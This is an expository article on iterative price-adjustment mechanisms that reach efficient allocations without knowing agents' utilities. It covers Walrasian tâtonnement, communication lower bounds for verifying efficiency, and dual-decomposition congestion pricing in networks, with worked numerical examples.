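# Iterative mechanisms that reach efficient outcomes without knowing agents' utilities: convergence and information requirements

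## The problem: reaching an efficient allocation without knowing what people want

An iterative mechanism is a procedure for dividing resources among people or firms, called agents, over repeated rounds. The designer, such as a government selling radio licences, a network operator sharing out a cable's capacity, or a planning office, sets the rules and runs the procedure. In each round, the designer announces terms, usually prices but sometimes tolls, payments or a proposed allocation, and the agents respond with what they would buy or do on those terms. The designer then adjusts the terms based on the responses and repeats the process until the responses give no reason for further change.

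The designer wants resources to go where people value them most, but where that is depends on information only the agents have. Each agent has a private utility, meaning their own valuation of the possible outcomes, which the designer cannot observe.

### What "efficient" means

An allocation is efficient (often "Pareto efficient") when no other feasible allocation would make someone better off and no one worse off. Efficiency rules out waste but doesn't ensure fairness. Levin points out in the lecture notes *General Equilibrium* (2006) that it can be efficient for one person to own everything, since any change would make that person worse off. A great many allocations can be efficient, so the designer has many acceptable targets.

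Money narrows the target. Suppose each agent's utility is the value of what they receive plus whatever money they end up with:

U_i = v_i(a) + t_i

Agent i's utility is v_i(a) + t_i, where a is the allocation, v_i(a) is the value agent i puts on it, and t_i is the money agent i receives (negative if the agent pays). Economists call this utility quasilinear. An agent's wealth does not change what it wants, and an extra dollar counts the same for everybody. Payments between agents cancel out, so total utility depends only on the sum of the v_i, and an allocation is efficient exactly when it maximizes that sum.

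In an example from the lecture slides *Pareto Concepts* (2019), capital values free trade at 12 and protection at 4, while labour values them at 2 and 9. Free trade has the larger total, 14 against 13, but labour would lose from a switch to free trade without compensation. If capital also pays labour 7.5, capital ends with 4.5 instead of 4 and labour with 9.5 instead of 9. Whenever the total is below its maximum, moving to the maximum with some set of payments can make everyone better off. The slides note that if some people value money more than others do, transferring a dollar no longer transfers one unit of utility, so total utility can't be separated from how it is divided. Quasilinear utility is a fair approximation for a firm buying network capacity but a poor one for a whole economy, where a change in prices makes some people richer and others poorer.

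### Two users and a capacity of ten

Suppose two users with quasilinear utility share a link with a capacity of 10. A share of size x is worth 6 log x to user one and 4 log x to user two (natural logarithms). At a share of x, a little more capacity is worth 6/x per unit to user one and 4/x to user two, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. The efficient split makes these marginal values equal, since otherwise shifting some capacity to the user with the higher marginal value would raise the total value. So 6/x₁ = 4/x₂ with x₁ + x₂ = 10, which gives shares of 6 and 4.

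Anyone who knew the two utilities could do that sum in a minute. The designer does not know them, and posts a price p per unit instead. User one buys until the marginal value falls to the price, and so asks for 6/p; user two asks for 4/p. Excess demand is the amount people ask for minus the amount available, here 10/p − 10. The designer changes the price by 0.1 times excess demand, which raises it when the users ask for too much and lowers it when they ask for too little. Starting from a price of 2:

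| Round | Price | User one asks for | User two asks for | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 3.00 | 2.00 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 4.00 | 2.67 | −3.33 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 5.14 | 3.43 | −1.43 |
| 4 | 1.024 | 5.86 | 3.91 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 1.001 | 6.00 | 4.00 | −0.01 |

The price approaches 1 and the shares approach 6 and 4. The efficient split has a total value of 16.30, slightly more than the 16.09 from an equal split.

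The price rule uses total demand and capacity, so the designer can run it unchanged on users whose utilities have quite different shapes, without knowing those shapes. If the designer knew in advance that a user's utility was a multiple of a logarithm, the first reply would be enough to find the multiple, since a request for 3 units at a price of 2 gives 3 × 2 = 6. The multiplier of 0.1 in the price rule matters because too large a step makes the price overshoot.

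### Equilibrium prices and the two welfare theorems

The resting point of this run is a simple case of a competitive, or Walrasian, equilibrium, which consists of prices and an allocation such that every agent gets the best bundle they can afford and every market clears. In an economy with many goods, an agent's budget is the market value of what they already own.

Excess demands in such an economy satisfy Walras's law. If everyone spends their whole budget, the value of what people want to acquire equals the value of what they want to give up. The value of excess demand, added up over all goods, is then zero, so p · z(p) = 0, where z(p) is the list of excess demands at prices p. This holds at any prices, so a shortage in one market always comes with a surplus in another. In the example, the second good is money. At a price of 2, the owner of the link wants 20 in exchange for ten units, but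 the users offer only 10. The unsold capacity, worth 10, matches a shortage of 10 in money.

Two theorems, which Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved in 1951, connect equilibrium with efficiency. Under the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is efficient. Suppose some other allocation made one person better off and no one worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded the better bundle at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought it, and everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. Together, the new bundles would cost more than everything in the economy is worth, so they cannot all exist. Levin's only assumption about tastes here is that people prefer more to less, but the model is demanding. It requires that markets exist for all goods, everyone faces the same prices, and nobody believes their own purchases affect those prices.

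The second welfare theorem is roughly the converse of the first. Any efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium at suitable prices, provided that someone first redistributes what people own. This theorem needs more assumptions. Levin assumes that utilities are continuous, increasing and concave, and that everybody starts with some of every good.

These theorems do not solve the designer's problem, as Segal explains in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, a survey of how much agents must reveal for a mechanism to work. The first theorem lets a designer who already has equilibrium prices confirm that an allocation is efficient, but it does not show how to find those prices. The second theorem gives a way to construct prices, but only from an efficient allocation and full information about the economy. A designer who had both could impose the allocation directly, without using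 prices.

### From groping markets to designed mechanisms

The French economist Léon Walras proposed an explanation of how markets find their prices in his *Éléments d'économie politique pure* (1874–77), calling the process *tâtonnement*, or groping. Somebody cries out prices at random, people work out what they would buy and sell, and no one trades unless every market clears. If some markets do not clear, the price of one good moves until its market does. Then the price of the next good moves, which probably upsets the first market again, and the process continues through all the goods. Walras argued that a price's effect on its own market would outweigh the spillovers from other markets, which would partly cancel out, so each pass would end nearer to equilibrium. Maks (2012), writing with Jan van Daal, calls this idea highly suggestive but finds no rigorous proof in it. Walras also drew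 a market in which supply and demand cross three times, and explained that at the middle crossing a small error in the price grows, moving the price away from that equilibrium.

Most textbooks put an auctioneer in charge of the groping. Maks points out that the word "auctioneer" appears nowhere in Walras's writings. In Walras's account, buyers outbid one another and sellers undercut one another, much as on the Paris Bourse, with no authority over them. Walras was describing what he thought markets do by themselves. Later economists added the auctioneer, which turned his description into a procedure that somebody could run.

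The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a "market socialism" in 1936 and 1937, according to Econlib's short biography of him. The government would own the major industries, and a central planning board would set their prices by trial and error, raising the price of goods in shortage and lowering the price of goods in surplus. Lange and Abba Lerner argued for this kind of planning against Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek.

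The lasting contribution was Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued that the economic problem is how to use knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality", and that economists had mistaken it for a problem of calculation. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as the existence of a half-idle machine or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and it is lost when turned into statistics for a central board. Prices let people adjust without having this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it now costs more. They use less of it and makers of substitutes adjust, though hardly any of them learn whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for the metal.

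Lange later thought that the electronic computer had disposed of the old objections, since it could solve the equations of a whole economy in under a second, but Hayek's point was that no one knows the utilities those equations contain. His argument is much stronger against a board that tries to collect all the information than against one that posts prices and watches demand, which leaves local knowledge with the people who have it. His stronger objection to the second kind of board is about speed. He saw the economic problem as mainly one of rapid adaptation to change, and the right prices may change while the board is still searching for them.

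Leonid Hurwicz, an economist at the University of Minnesota, turned the planning debate into a research programme. The debate directly inspired him, according to Maskin (2015), *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2007). Markets, planning boards and auctions are all mechanisms under this definition, so economists can compare them. Economists had usually taken the economic system as given, but *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) treats it as the unknown to solve for, as the word "design" indicates.

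### Why not simply ask?

A designer who doesn't know agents' utilities could ask everyone to report them in full and then compute the best allocation, but Segal lists three reasons why this is often impractical. First, the reports may be impossibly long. A bidder for 30 different licences whose value for one depends on which others they win would have to report values for more than a billion possible bundles. Second, agents may not know their own utilities until they have spent time and money working them out, and most of that effort would go into outcomes that never come up. Third, the more information agents reveal, the more ways the designer or other agents have to exploit it.

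Full reports also contain more information than the task requires. In Segal's smallest example, two agents each value a single object at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values takes four bits, or four yes-or-no answers, but two bits are enough to ensure that the object goes to someone who values it most. Agent one says whether their value is "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3), and agent two then says who should get the object. Agent two claims it after "low" unless their own value is 0, and after "high" only if their value is 3.

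This works because agent two hears agent one before speaking, which is the reason for having rounds. *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2012) measures the benefit in an example where two producers with private costs may each send one yes-or-no message. With full knowledge of the costs, the expected gain from production is 12. If the producers answer at the same time, the smallest possible loss is 2. If the second hears the first before answering, the loss falls to 1.5, because the most useful thing to report about the second producer's cost depends on the first producer's cost.

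### Four questions for any such procedure

Is the resting point efficient? Does the process get there? How much must people communicate along the way? And will they answer truthfully?

The run with the two users does well on the first three. When the price settles, both users value a little more capacity at exactly the price, so reallocating capacity cannot raise the total value. This would fail if one user's traffic slowed down the other's, because the price would not reflect that delay. The price gets close to equilibrium in five rounds, although Walras's three crossings show that no general law guarantees this. Each user sends one number per round, but this burden grows quickly when the goods are bundles of licences instead of shares of capacity.

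In this example, a user can gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose user two answers honestly while user one asks for 5/p at every price instead of 6/p. The price then settles at 0.9. User one gets 5.56 units instead of 6 but pays 5 instead of 6, so their utility is 5.29 instead of 4.75. The total value of the allocation falls slightly. Honest answers are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's message is their best choice given the others' messages. In 1972 Hurwicz called a mechanism incentive compatible if honest answers do form a Nash equilibrium, and he showed that in small exchange economies no efficient mechanism that people join voluntarily can always have this property.

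## How much must be announced to confirm that an allocation is efficient

We assume for now that every agent answers honestly, so the only difficulty is how much they must communicate. When the price of the shared link settles at 1, with shares of 6 and 4, these three numbers are enough to prove that the split is efficient, although they contain very little of what the users know about their own utilities. Every mechanism that reliably reaches an efficient allocation produces such a proof along the way, whatever messages it uses, so it needs at least as much communication as the shortest proof.

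### Proof by unanimous acceptance

In economics, verification means confirming that a proposed allocation is efficient, as opposed to finding one. Segal describes it with an imaginary oracle who knows everyone's utility and has to convince an outsider who knows nobody's. The oracle publicly announces a message and an allocation, and each agent accepts or rejects the message based only on their own utility. Whatever the utilities are, the oracle must have some message that everyone would accept, and whenever everyone accepts, the allocation must be efficient.

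The message space is the set of all messages the oracle might need. If it contains M messages, naming one of them takes log₂ M bits. If the messages are lists of real numbers, economists measure the space by its dimension, which is the number of entries in each list.

Each agent judges a message using only its own utility. So if a message is acceptable to both agents in each of two situations, it is also acceptable when agent one has its utility from the first situation and agent two has its utility from the second. Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, call this the crossing condition, and the lower bounds on communication depend on it.

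The length of the shortest message an oracle needs to verify an efficient allocation is a lower bound on what any iterative mechanism must communicate, even though no real mechanism has an oracle. Take any mechanism that always ends at an efficient allocation, however many rounds it uses. The oracle can predict every answer, so it can write out the whole conversation in advance. Each agent accepts if the answers attributed to them are the ones they would have given. If everyone accepts, the transcript is correct and ends at an efficient allocation. Verification therefore never requires more communication than the mechanism itself.

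A competitive equilibrium is a verification message. The oracle announces prices and an allocation, and each agent accepts if their bundle is the best they can afford. By the first welfare theorem, unanimous acceptance proves efficiency. For the link, the message is only two numbers, the price and user one's share, since user two gets the rest. The run that found them took five prices and ten requests. Segal treats a verification message as the point where such a run settles. In each round, the designer announces a candidate message, and the agents' replies show which way to change it to make it more acceptable.

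### One object and sixteen states

The single object that two agents each value at 0, 1, 2 or 3 is small enough to lay out completely. Segal sets full reports and the two-bit procedure, which he calls bisection, beside two other ways of finding an agent who values it most:

| Protocol | What the agents say | Bits | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | Both report their values | 4 | 16 |
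| One-sided revelation | Agent one reports a value, then agent two names the winner | 3 | 7 |
| English auction | They take turns saying "raise" or "stop" as the price climbs | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| Bisection | Agent one says "low" or "high", then agent two names the winner | 2 | 4 |

In the auction, the price starts at 0 and agent two speaks first. An agent says "raise" if their value is above the current price and "stop" otherwise, and an agent who stops loses the object to the other. Agent one speaks at a price of 1. Agent two speaks again at a price of 2 and wins the object by saying "raise" again. The auction ends after one bit if agent two's value is 0. If all sixteen combinations of values are equally likely, it averages 2.125 bits, slightly more than bisection.

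The last column of the table counts rectangles, which come from a picture of all the possible states. Each cell below shows who should get the object:

| | Agent two: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent one: 0** | either | two | two | two |
| **1** | one | either | two | two |
| **2** | one | one | either | two |
| **3** | one | one | one | either |

Each agent's announcements depend only on that agent's own value, so agent one's rule out whole rows and agent two's rule out whole columns. The states still possible at any point are therefore some rows crossed with some columns, which computer scientists call a rectangle even when the rows are not adjacent. A protocol can stop once a single allocation is efficient in every cell of the remaining rectangle. Bisection, for example, ends in one of four such rectangles. If agent one says "low" and agent two claims the object, the rectangle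 is the top two rows crossed with the last three columns, and giving the object to agent two is efficient in all six cells.

The crossing condition shows why no protocol can guarantee success with fewer than two bits. Suppose the oracle used the same message when both values are 1 and when both are 3. The agents would then also accept that message when agent one's value is 1 and agent two's is 3, and when these values are swapped. The object must go to agent two in the first case and to agent one in the second, so the same message cannot confirm an efficient allocation in both. The same argument applies to any two cells on the diagonal, so the four diagonal cells need four different messages, which requires two bits.

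If values can be any number between 0 and 1, the diagonal has infinitely many cells, and the oracle must announce an exact real number. Agent one can provide this number by reporting their value, and agent two then names the winner with one bit. If the designer can accept a loss of up to ε, agent one can round the report, which reduces the requirement to about log₂(1/ε) bits, or seven for a loss of 0.01.

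### Several divisible goods

Now let there be N agents and L divisible goods. Assume that utilities are smooth and preferences convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. A full description of such a utility takes infinitely many numbers, but a competitive equilibrium takes only NL − 1. The prices take L − 1 because only their ratios matter, and the allocation takes (N − 1)L because the last agent gets whatever is left. Announcing these prices and the allocation can confirm any efficient allocation in which everyone gets some of every good.

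The designer needs to confirm only one efficient allocation, which allows a further saving. Fix what each agent owns at the start, and consider only equilibria in which each agent's bundle costs exactly what their endowment is worth. An agent's quantity of the last good then follows from the prices and the other quantities, and the count falls to

(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1).

With three agents and four goods, the message contains 3 relative prices, plus 3 quantities for each of two agents, for a total of 9 numbers instead of 11. The third agent's bundle follows by subtraction.

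Giving everything to agent one is efficient whatever the utilities are, so a mechanism that always does this needs no message. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, therefore requires an allocation to leave every agent with some minimum amount, which also rules out allocations arbitrarily close to giving one agent everything. Under this restriction, any mechanism needs at least N(L − 1) numbers to confirm that an allocation is efficient, where N is the number of agents and L is the number of goods.

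The proof uses a small family of economies that is already varied enough to need that many. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, agent i has the utility

u_i = x_i1^α_i1 × x_i2^α_i2 × … × x_iL^α_iL,

where x_il is the amount of good l that agent i receives and the exponents α_il are positive and add up to 1. Each exponent is the share of wealth that the agent spends on that good. An agent therefore has L − 1 free exponents, and the whole economy has N(L − 1).

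An equilibrium reveals all of the agents' Cobb-Douglas exponents. For example, an agent who accepts the bundle (2, 1, 4, 1) at prices (1, 2, 0.5, 4) spends 2, 2, 2 and 4 out of a total of 10, so the exponents must be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Two different Cobb-Douglas economies can therefore never share an equilibrium message.

Leaving out prices does not reduce the number of dimensions a message needs. Suppose one message proved that an allocation x is efficient in both economies A and B, and that x gives everyone some of every good. By the crossing condition, everyone would still accept the message if agent one came from B and the rest from A, so x would have to be efficient in this mixed economy too. At such an allocation, all agents must be willing to trade one good for another at the same rates. Agent one from A and agent one from B must therefore both have the same rates at x as the other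 agents in A, and so the same rates as each other. A Cobb-Douglas agent's rate between goods k and l is α_k x_l / (α_l x_k), so equal rates at the same bundle mean equal exponents. Repeating the argument for each agent shows that A and B are the same economy. Every economy in the family therefore needs its own message, and the family has N(L − 1) dimensions.

### The theorems of the 1970s and after

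Hurwicz proved the lower bound for mechanisms whose messages are lists of real numbers. If such a mechanism respects the privacy of utilities and reaches efficient allocations wherever competitive equilibrium does, its list is at least as long as the competitive mechanism's. Mount and Reiter reached this result independently and extended it to much more general kinds of message. They considered mechanisms that produce only efficient allocations, can reach every efficient allocation after some redistribution of endowments, and give a result that is unique up to indifference. Under a continuity condition, the message space of any such mechanism is at least as large as the competitive mechanism's. They proved this for Cobb-Douglas economies, and it extends to any class that includes them, because a mechanism that works for the whole class must also work for the Cobb-Douglas economies.

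Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, ruled out, under stronger conditions, a rival mechanism with a message space the same size as the competitive mechanism's. The mechanism must be efficient and private, and must leave nobody worse off than with their endowment. Its message space must be connected, with exactly N(L − 1) dimensions. Each Cobb-Douglas economy must have a single message that varies continuously with the economy, and the messages for these economies must form a closed set. Any mechanism that meets these conditions is the competitive mechanism with its messages relabelled.

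The condition that nobody loses is essential. Jordan describes a mechanism that doubles everyone's exponent on good one and then computes the competitive equilibrium of the altered economy. The result is efficient for the true utilities, because the doubling changes everyone's trading rates by the same factor, and it is reached without lengthening the messages. Suppose two agents, each with exponents of ½ and ½, own (3, 1) and (1, 3). In the true equilibrium, each gets (2, 2). After the doubling, good one costs twice as much as good two, and the agent who owns more of it gets about (2.33, 2.33). The other gets about (1.67, 1.67), which gives a utility of 1.67, less than the 1.73 from keeping the endowment.

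Some other goals require more numbers. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of utilities while leaving nobody worse off would take NL numbers, or 12 instead of 9 for three agents and four goods. The minimum also depends on how a mechanism communicates. In parametric communication, the centre broadcasts a message and agents then choose their own bundles in private. Chander's *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation* (1983) finds that a class of parametric processes can generally decentralize information further than other processes. Within that class, the Taylor process, which draws on the economist Fred Taylor's ideas for planning a socialist economy, requires the least information.

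### Stopping many numbers from hiding in one

Counting real numbers is meaningless unless we restrict how agents encode them. Otherwise, an agent could send 0.123 and 0.456 as the single number 0.142536 by interleaving their digits. The same trick would pack all nine numbers of the example into one, which would make the theorems false.

Continuity conditions exclude such codes. Mount and Reiter require that, near any economy, messages can be chosen so that a small change in utilities produces a small change in the message. Interleaving breaks this rule. If the first number rises from 0.4999 to 0.5000 while the second stays at 0.7, the code jumps from about 0.479 to 0.570.

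Jordan needs more than this because a mechanism can also encode information in the shape of its message space. He constructs an example whose message space consists of separate sheets, one for each possible transfer of income between two agents. The choice of sheet conveys an additional real number, the size of the transfer, but each sheet has the same dimension as the competitive message space, so the dimension count does not include it. Requiring a connected space rules out this construction.

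Continuity also excludes some sensible mechanisms. When one agent reports a value between 0 and 1 and the other names the winner, the message jumps wherever the winner changes. A strict continuity rule would require two real numbers, although one number and one bit are enough. Segal and the computer scientist Noam Nisan instead measure the distance between two messages by comparing the sets of utilities for which agents would accept each one. Packing several numbers into one then gives no advantage, because a tiny error in the packed number becomes a large error in what it means. Under this measure, a message of dimension d can confirm an allocation to within ε with roughly d log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 90 bits for nine dimensions and an error of 0.001.

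### Deriving prices from the least informative message

The theorems of Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter, and Jordan compare only continuous mechanisms. They leave open whether a discontinuous mechanism, or one with a slightly larger message space, could reach efficient allocations without revealing any prices. Segal ruled out such mechanisms for a large class of problems by asking which messages reveal the least. One message reveals less than another if the agents would accept it in every state where they would accept the other, and in some other states too.

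The single-object example shows how the method works. Suppose agent one values the object at 0 and agent two values it at 2. The method starts from the message that states both values and gives the object to agent two. It then weakens the statement about agent one as far as possible. Giving the object to agent two is efficient as long as agent one's value is at most 2, so "0" becomes "at most 2". Next, it weakens the statement about agent two. Since agent one's value may now be as high as 2, agent two's must be at least 2. The result is a price of 2, at which agent two is willing to buy and agent one is willing not to. The agents would accept this message in six of the sixteen states, compared with one for the original message. Weakening the statement about agent two first also gives a price, but that price is 0.

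With divisible goods, Segal gives each agent a budget set, a set of bundles that the agent must find no better than the proposed one. He shrinks these sets one agent at a time until any further shrinking would spoil the proof of efficiency. To prove that an allocation is efficient, the message must establish that all agents would trade at the same rates, p, at their proposed bundles. For an agent with smooth, convex preferences, this is equivalent to the proposed bundle being the best of all those that cost no more at prices p. Each budget set therefore stops shrinking at the straight line that p defines, and because p is the same for everybody, the result is a competitive equilibrium.

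The argument does not assume prices, so it also covers mechanisms that never mention them. In a smooth convex economy, any communication that reliably finds an efficient allocation in which everyone receives something also reveals enough to calculate supporting prices. This holds even if all the agents are honest, so prices are needed just to combine what different people know, apart from the incentives that many economists use to justify them.

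The result depends on smooth utilities. In an example from Segal, two agents equally divide two units of each of two goods. Suppose agent one wants the goods only in equal amounts, like left and right gloves. Making agent one better off would then require taking some of both goods from agent two, who would be worse off if they prefer more of each good. The allocation is therefore efficient, and confirming this takes no information about the rates at which agent two would trade one good for the other.

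The need for prices also depends on the goal. An efficient allocation stays efficient when the agents come to like it more relative to the alternatives. But if the goal were to give the object to the agent who values it less, no price could confirm the choice. Any price that supports giving it to agent two would still do so if agent two's value were 3 and agent one's were 0, even though the object should then go to agent one. Budget sets, though not always ordinary prices, remain necessary for several other goals, including approximate efficiency and matchings between workers and firms that no group would want to leave.

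### What the counts leave out

The theorems measure the size of the final message, which confirms that the allocation is efficient. Finding that message can take far more communication than checking it. Segal gives the example of two managers who must choose a pair of workers from 3m candidates. Each candidate speaks one of 2m languages, half of which have two speakers and half one. Manager one knows who speaks what and needs a pair who share a language. Manager two will accept only workers from a private list of 2m + 1 names. A suitable pair always exists because the list has more names than there are languages. Each manager can easily check a proposed pair, and naming it takes about 24 bits with 3,000 candidates, but the number of bits needed to find it grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

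Finding an efficient allocation takes at most exponentially more communication than verifying one. If every verification message has b bits, the designer can try all 2^b messages and ask each agent about each one. This bound is of little use when b is large, and the dimension of the message space does not determine whether prices converge or how fast.

The theorems also require proof of efficiency in every state, which can take much more communication than being right nearly every time. Segal considers a public good that each person values at either 1 or 0. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each has a 60 percent chance of valuing the good at 1, and building it is efficient if at least 500 do. Building it without asking anyone is almost certainly efficient. Proving that requires naming 500 people who value the good, and a message system needs at least 368 bits to have even a 50 percent chance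 of producing a correct list.

Without convex preferences, there may be no price per unit at which demand equals supply. Suppose each of the link's two users needs 6 of its 10 units to run a service worth 12, and has no use for any other amount. Below a price of 2 per unit, they ask for 12 units in total, and above it they ask for none. At exactly 2, they may ask for 0, 6 or 12, but never 10. Segal's shrinking argument still works, but it ends with a separate price for each agent and each complete allocation. With K possible allocations, confirming efficiency takes (N − 1)(K − 1) numbers. This count is infinite for a divisible good and grows exponentially with the number of items when goods are indivisible. It can exaggerate the difficulty, though. For one divisible good shared between two agents, Nisan and Segal found a procedure that gets within ε of the largest total value using a number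 of bits proportional to 1/ε.

The results so far assume that agents report honestly. In one-sided revelation, agent one's report is a price that supports the allocation, but an agent who had to pay that price would gain by reporting a lower one. *Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal, 2010) finds that making the desired outcome a Nash equilibrium of a one-stage mechanism takes essentially the same message space as verifying that outcome.

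## Pricing shared capacity when utility is measured in money

The shared link is close to the ideal case for adjusting a price. Utilities are quasilinear and concave, so each further unit is worth no more than the one before, and the designer can divide the capacity into shares of any size. A single function then explains why the price settles at the efficient split, how quickly it gets there, and how large an adjustment is safe.

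### One private problem per user

Suppose N users share a capacity C, and a share of x_i is worth v_i(x_i) to user i. The designer wants to

maximize v₁(x₁) + … + v_N(x_N), subject to x₁ + … + x_N ≤ C.

Only the capacity limit ties the users together. We can replace it with a price p on every unit of total demand above C:

L(x, p) = Σ v_i(x_i) − p (Σ x_i − C).

This expression is the problem's Lagrangian. Grouping its terms by user gives

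L(x, p) = Σ [v_i(x_i) − p x_i] + pC.

Each bracket contains one user's value minus that user's payment, and nothing about anyone else. The largest value the Lagrangian can reach at a price p is called the dual function:

D(p) = Σ max [v_i(x_i) − p x_i] + pC.

User i solves the i-th maximization by buying the share they like best at price p, so the designer never needs to see v_i. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) calls this approach dual decomposition.

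The dual function D(p) is never below the largest total value. When the shares fit within the capacity, the term −p(Σ x_i − C) is zero or positive, so the Lagrangian is at least the total value, and D(p) is at least the Lagrangian. With concave utilities, the minimum of D equals the largest total value, and at the minimizing price the users' own choices can form an efficient allocation. For the two users whose shares are worth 6 log x and 4 log x, D(p) = 6.30 + 10p − 10 log p. Its minimum, at p = 1, is 16.30, the total value of the 6-and-4 split.

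If the price rises slightly, each user's net benefit falls by the increase times the number of units they buy. They also buy a little less, but this has no first-order effect because they were already buying the best amount. The term pC rises by the increase times C. The slope of D is therefore capacity minus demand, which is excess demand with its sign reversed. D is also convex, because each user's term is the maximum of a family of straight lines in p.

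Raising the price in proportion to excess demand is therefore gradient descent on the convex function D, with each step proportional to the slope. In the run that started from a price of 2, D falls from 19.36 to 17.24, 16.42 and 16.30. The designer cannot calculate D, because it depends on private utilities, but the method needs only the slope at each price, which the designer can get from the users' requests.

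The same split works when supply also responds to price. *Resource Allocation in Electricity Markets with Budget Constrained Customers* (2026) starts with a power grid that has generators as well as customers. At a given price, each customer chooses how much power to use, the generating side chooses the output that maximizes revenue minus cost, and the process converges under standard step-size conditions. The paper is mainly about customers with limited budgets, whose demand depends on their wealth as well as on the price.

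### How large a step is safe

Let s be the step, the number that multiplies excess demand in the price rule, and suppose total demand falls by K units for each unit increase in price. If the price is too high by a small amount e, excess demand is about −Ke, so the rule lowers the price by sKe and leaves an error of (1 − sK)e. This error is smaller than e in size if sK is below 2, but if sK is above 2 the price overshoots by more than e.

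For the two users, demand is 10/p, so K = 10 near the equilibrium price of 1, and each round multiplies the error by about 1 − 10s. Steps below 0.2 converge. The table shows the price in five successive rounds, starting from 1.1:

| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.100 | 1.055 | 1.029 | 1.015 | 1.007 |
| 0.10 | 1.100 | 1.009 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
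| 0.15 | 1.100 | 0.964 | 1.020 | 0.990 | 1.005 |
| 0.25 | 1.100 | 0.873 | 1.237 | 0.758 | 1.557 |

With a step of 0.1, the multiplier is zero and an error of e becomes e²/(1 + e), so a 10 percent error falls below 1 percent in one round. With a step of 0.25, the multiplier is −1.5, and the swings widen until the price alternates between roughly 0.7 and 1.8. Users ask for about 14 units at the lower price and about 5.5 at the higher price.

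The ideal step of 0.1 is 1/K, and K depends on the users' private utilities. The designer therefore needs to know something about the users, although a bound on how sharply they respond to price is enough. Newton's method would choose the step automatically by dividing excess demand by its slope, but Low and Lapsley (1999) point out in *Optimization Flow Control—I* that this would require the designer to know the second derivatives of the users' utilities.

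Their convergence theorem assumes that every utility is increasing and strictly concave, that every user's rate stays between a minimum and a maximum, and that no user's demand ever changes by more than α per unit of price. For a single link with S users, the price rule then reaches the efficient rates from any starting price if the step is less than 2/(αS). If each of our two users can ask for at most 10 units, α is 25, which is how much user two's demand changes per unit of price when asking for 10. The theorem then guarantees convergence for steps below 0.04, a fifth of the limit that applies near equilibrium. With a step of 0.04, the error near equilibrium still shrinks by about 40 percent a round.

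Without a maximum rate there is no such bound, because logarithmic demand grows without limit as the price approaches zero. Starting from a price of 0.05, the users ask for 200 units, and a step of 0.1 raises the price to 19.05. The price then falls by less than 1 per round and takes 23 rounds to return to 1.01. A designer who knows nothing about K can use steps that shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite. This avoids having to find a safe fixed step, but the later adjustments become very small.

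### Networks of links

In October 1986, the throughput of an Internet link between the University of California's Berkeley campus and a laboratory 400 yards away fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. According to Low's *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control* (2017), the network's protocols had no effective way to stop senders from overloading it. Van Jacobson's algorithm, published two years later, made senders adjust their rates to congestion. A mathematical account of what such algorithms achieve began in the late 1990s with the work of the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly.

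The problem is called network utility maximization. Link l has capacity c_l, each user sends data along a fixed route of one or more links, and the aim is to maximize the sum of v_i(x_i) without overloading any link. The Lagrangian now has a price p_l for each link, and it splits up as before, except that a user pays the sum of the prices along their route. Low and Lapsley's procedure repeats two steps:

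1. Each link adds s times its excess demand to its price, and sets the price to zero if the result is negative.
2. Each user adds up the prices along their route and chooses the rate that maximizes their value minus their payment.

Setting a link's price requires only its capacity and the total traffic passing through it, not who is sending the traffic or what it is worth. Users need to know their own utility and a single total price, but not the layout of the network, the other users or the prices of individual links.

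Suppose two links, each with a capacity of 10, form a line. One user sends data across both links, and each link also has one local user. Every user's utility is log x, where x is the amount that user sends. The procedure converges to a price of 0.15 per unit on each link. The local users pay 0.15 per unit and send 6.67 units each, while the user who sends across both links pays 0.30 per unit and sends 3.33, because each unit uses capacity on both links.

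With logarithmic utilities, the resulting allocation is proportionally fair, in Kelly's term, meaning that moving to any other feasible allocation would produce percentage changes that sum to zero or less. For example, cutting off the long route would reduce its user's share by 100 percent and increase each local user's share by 50 percent, for a sum of zero.

The convergence condition for a network is

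0 < s < 2/(αLS),

where L is the number of links on the longest route and S is the number of users on the busiest link. A change in one link's price reaches up to S users, each of whom changes their traffic by at most α per unit of price on up to L links, so the product bounds how strongly the whole network responds. The efficient rates are unique, but the link prices need not be. If every user of two links crosses both, only the sum of the two prices matters.

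Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, had already proved that two classes of algorithm are stable. In "primal" algorithms, users gradually adjust their rates in response to congestion signals, and in "dual" algorithms, links gradually adjust their prices. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until equilibrium, which proves convergence. For price adjustment, the dual function can serve as the Lyapunov function. In Low's continuous-time model of a link, it falls at a rate equal to excess demand squared, divided by capacity. Kelly and colleagues make the connection with Walras explicit by listing "tatonnement" among their keywords.

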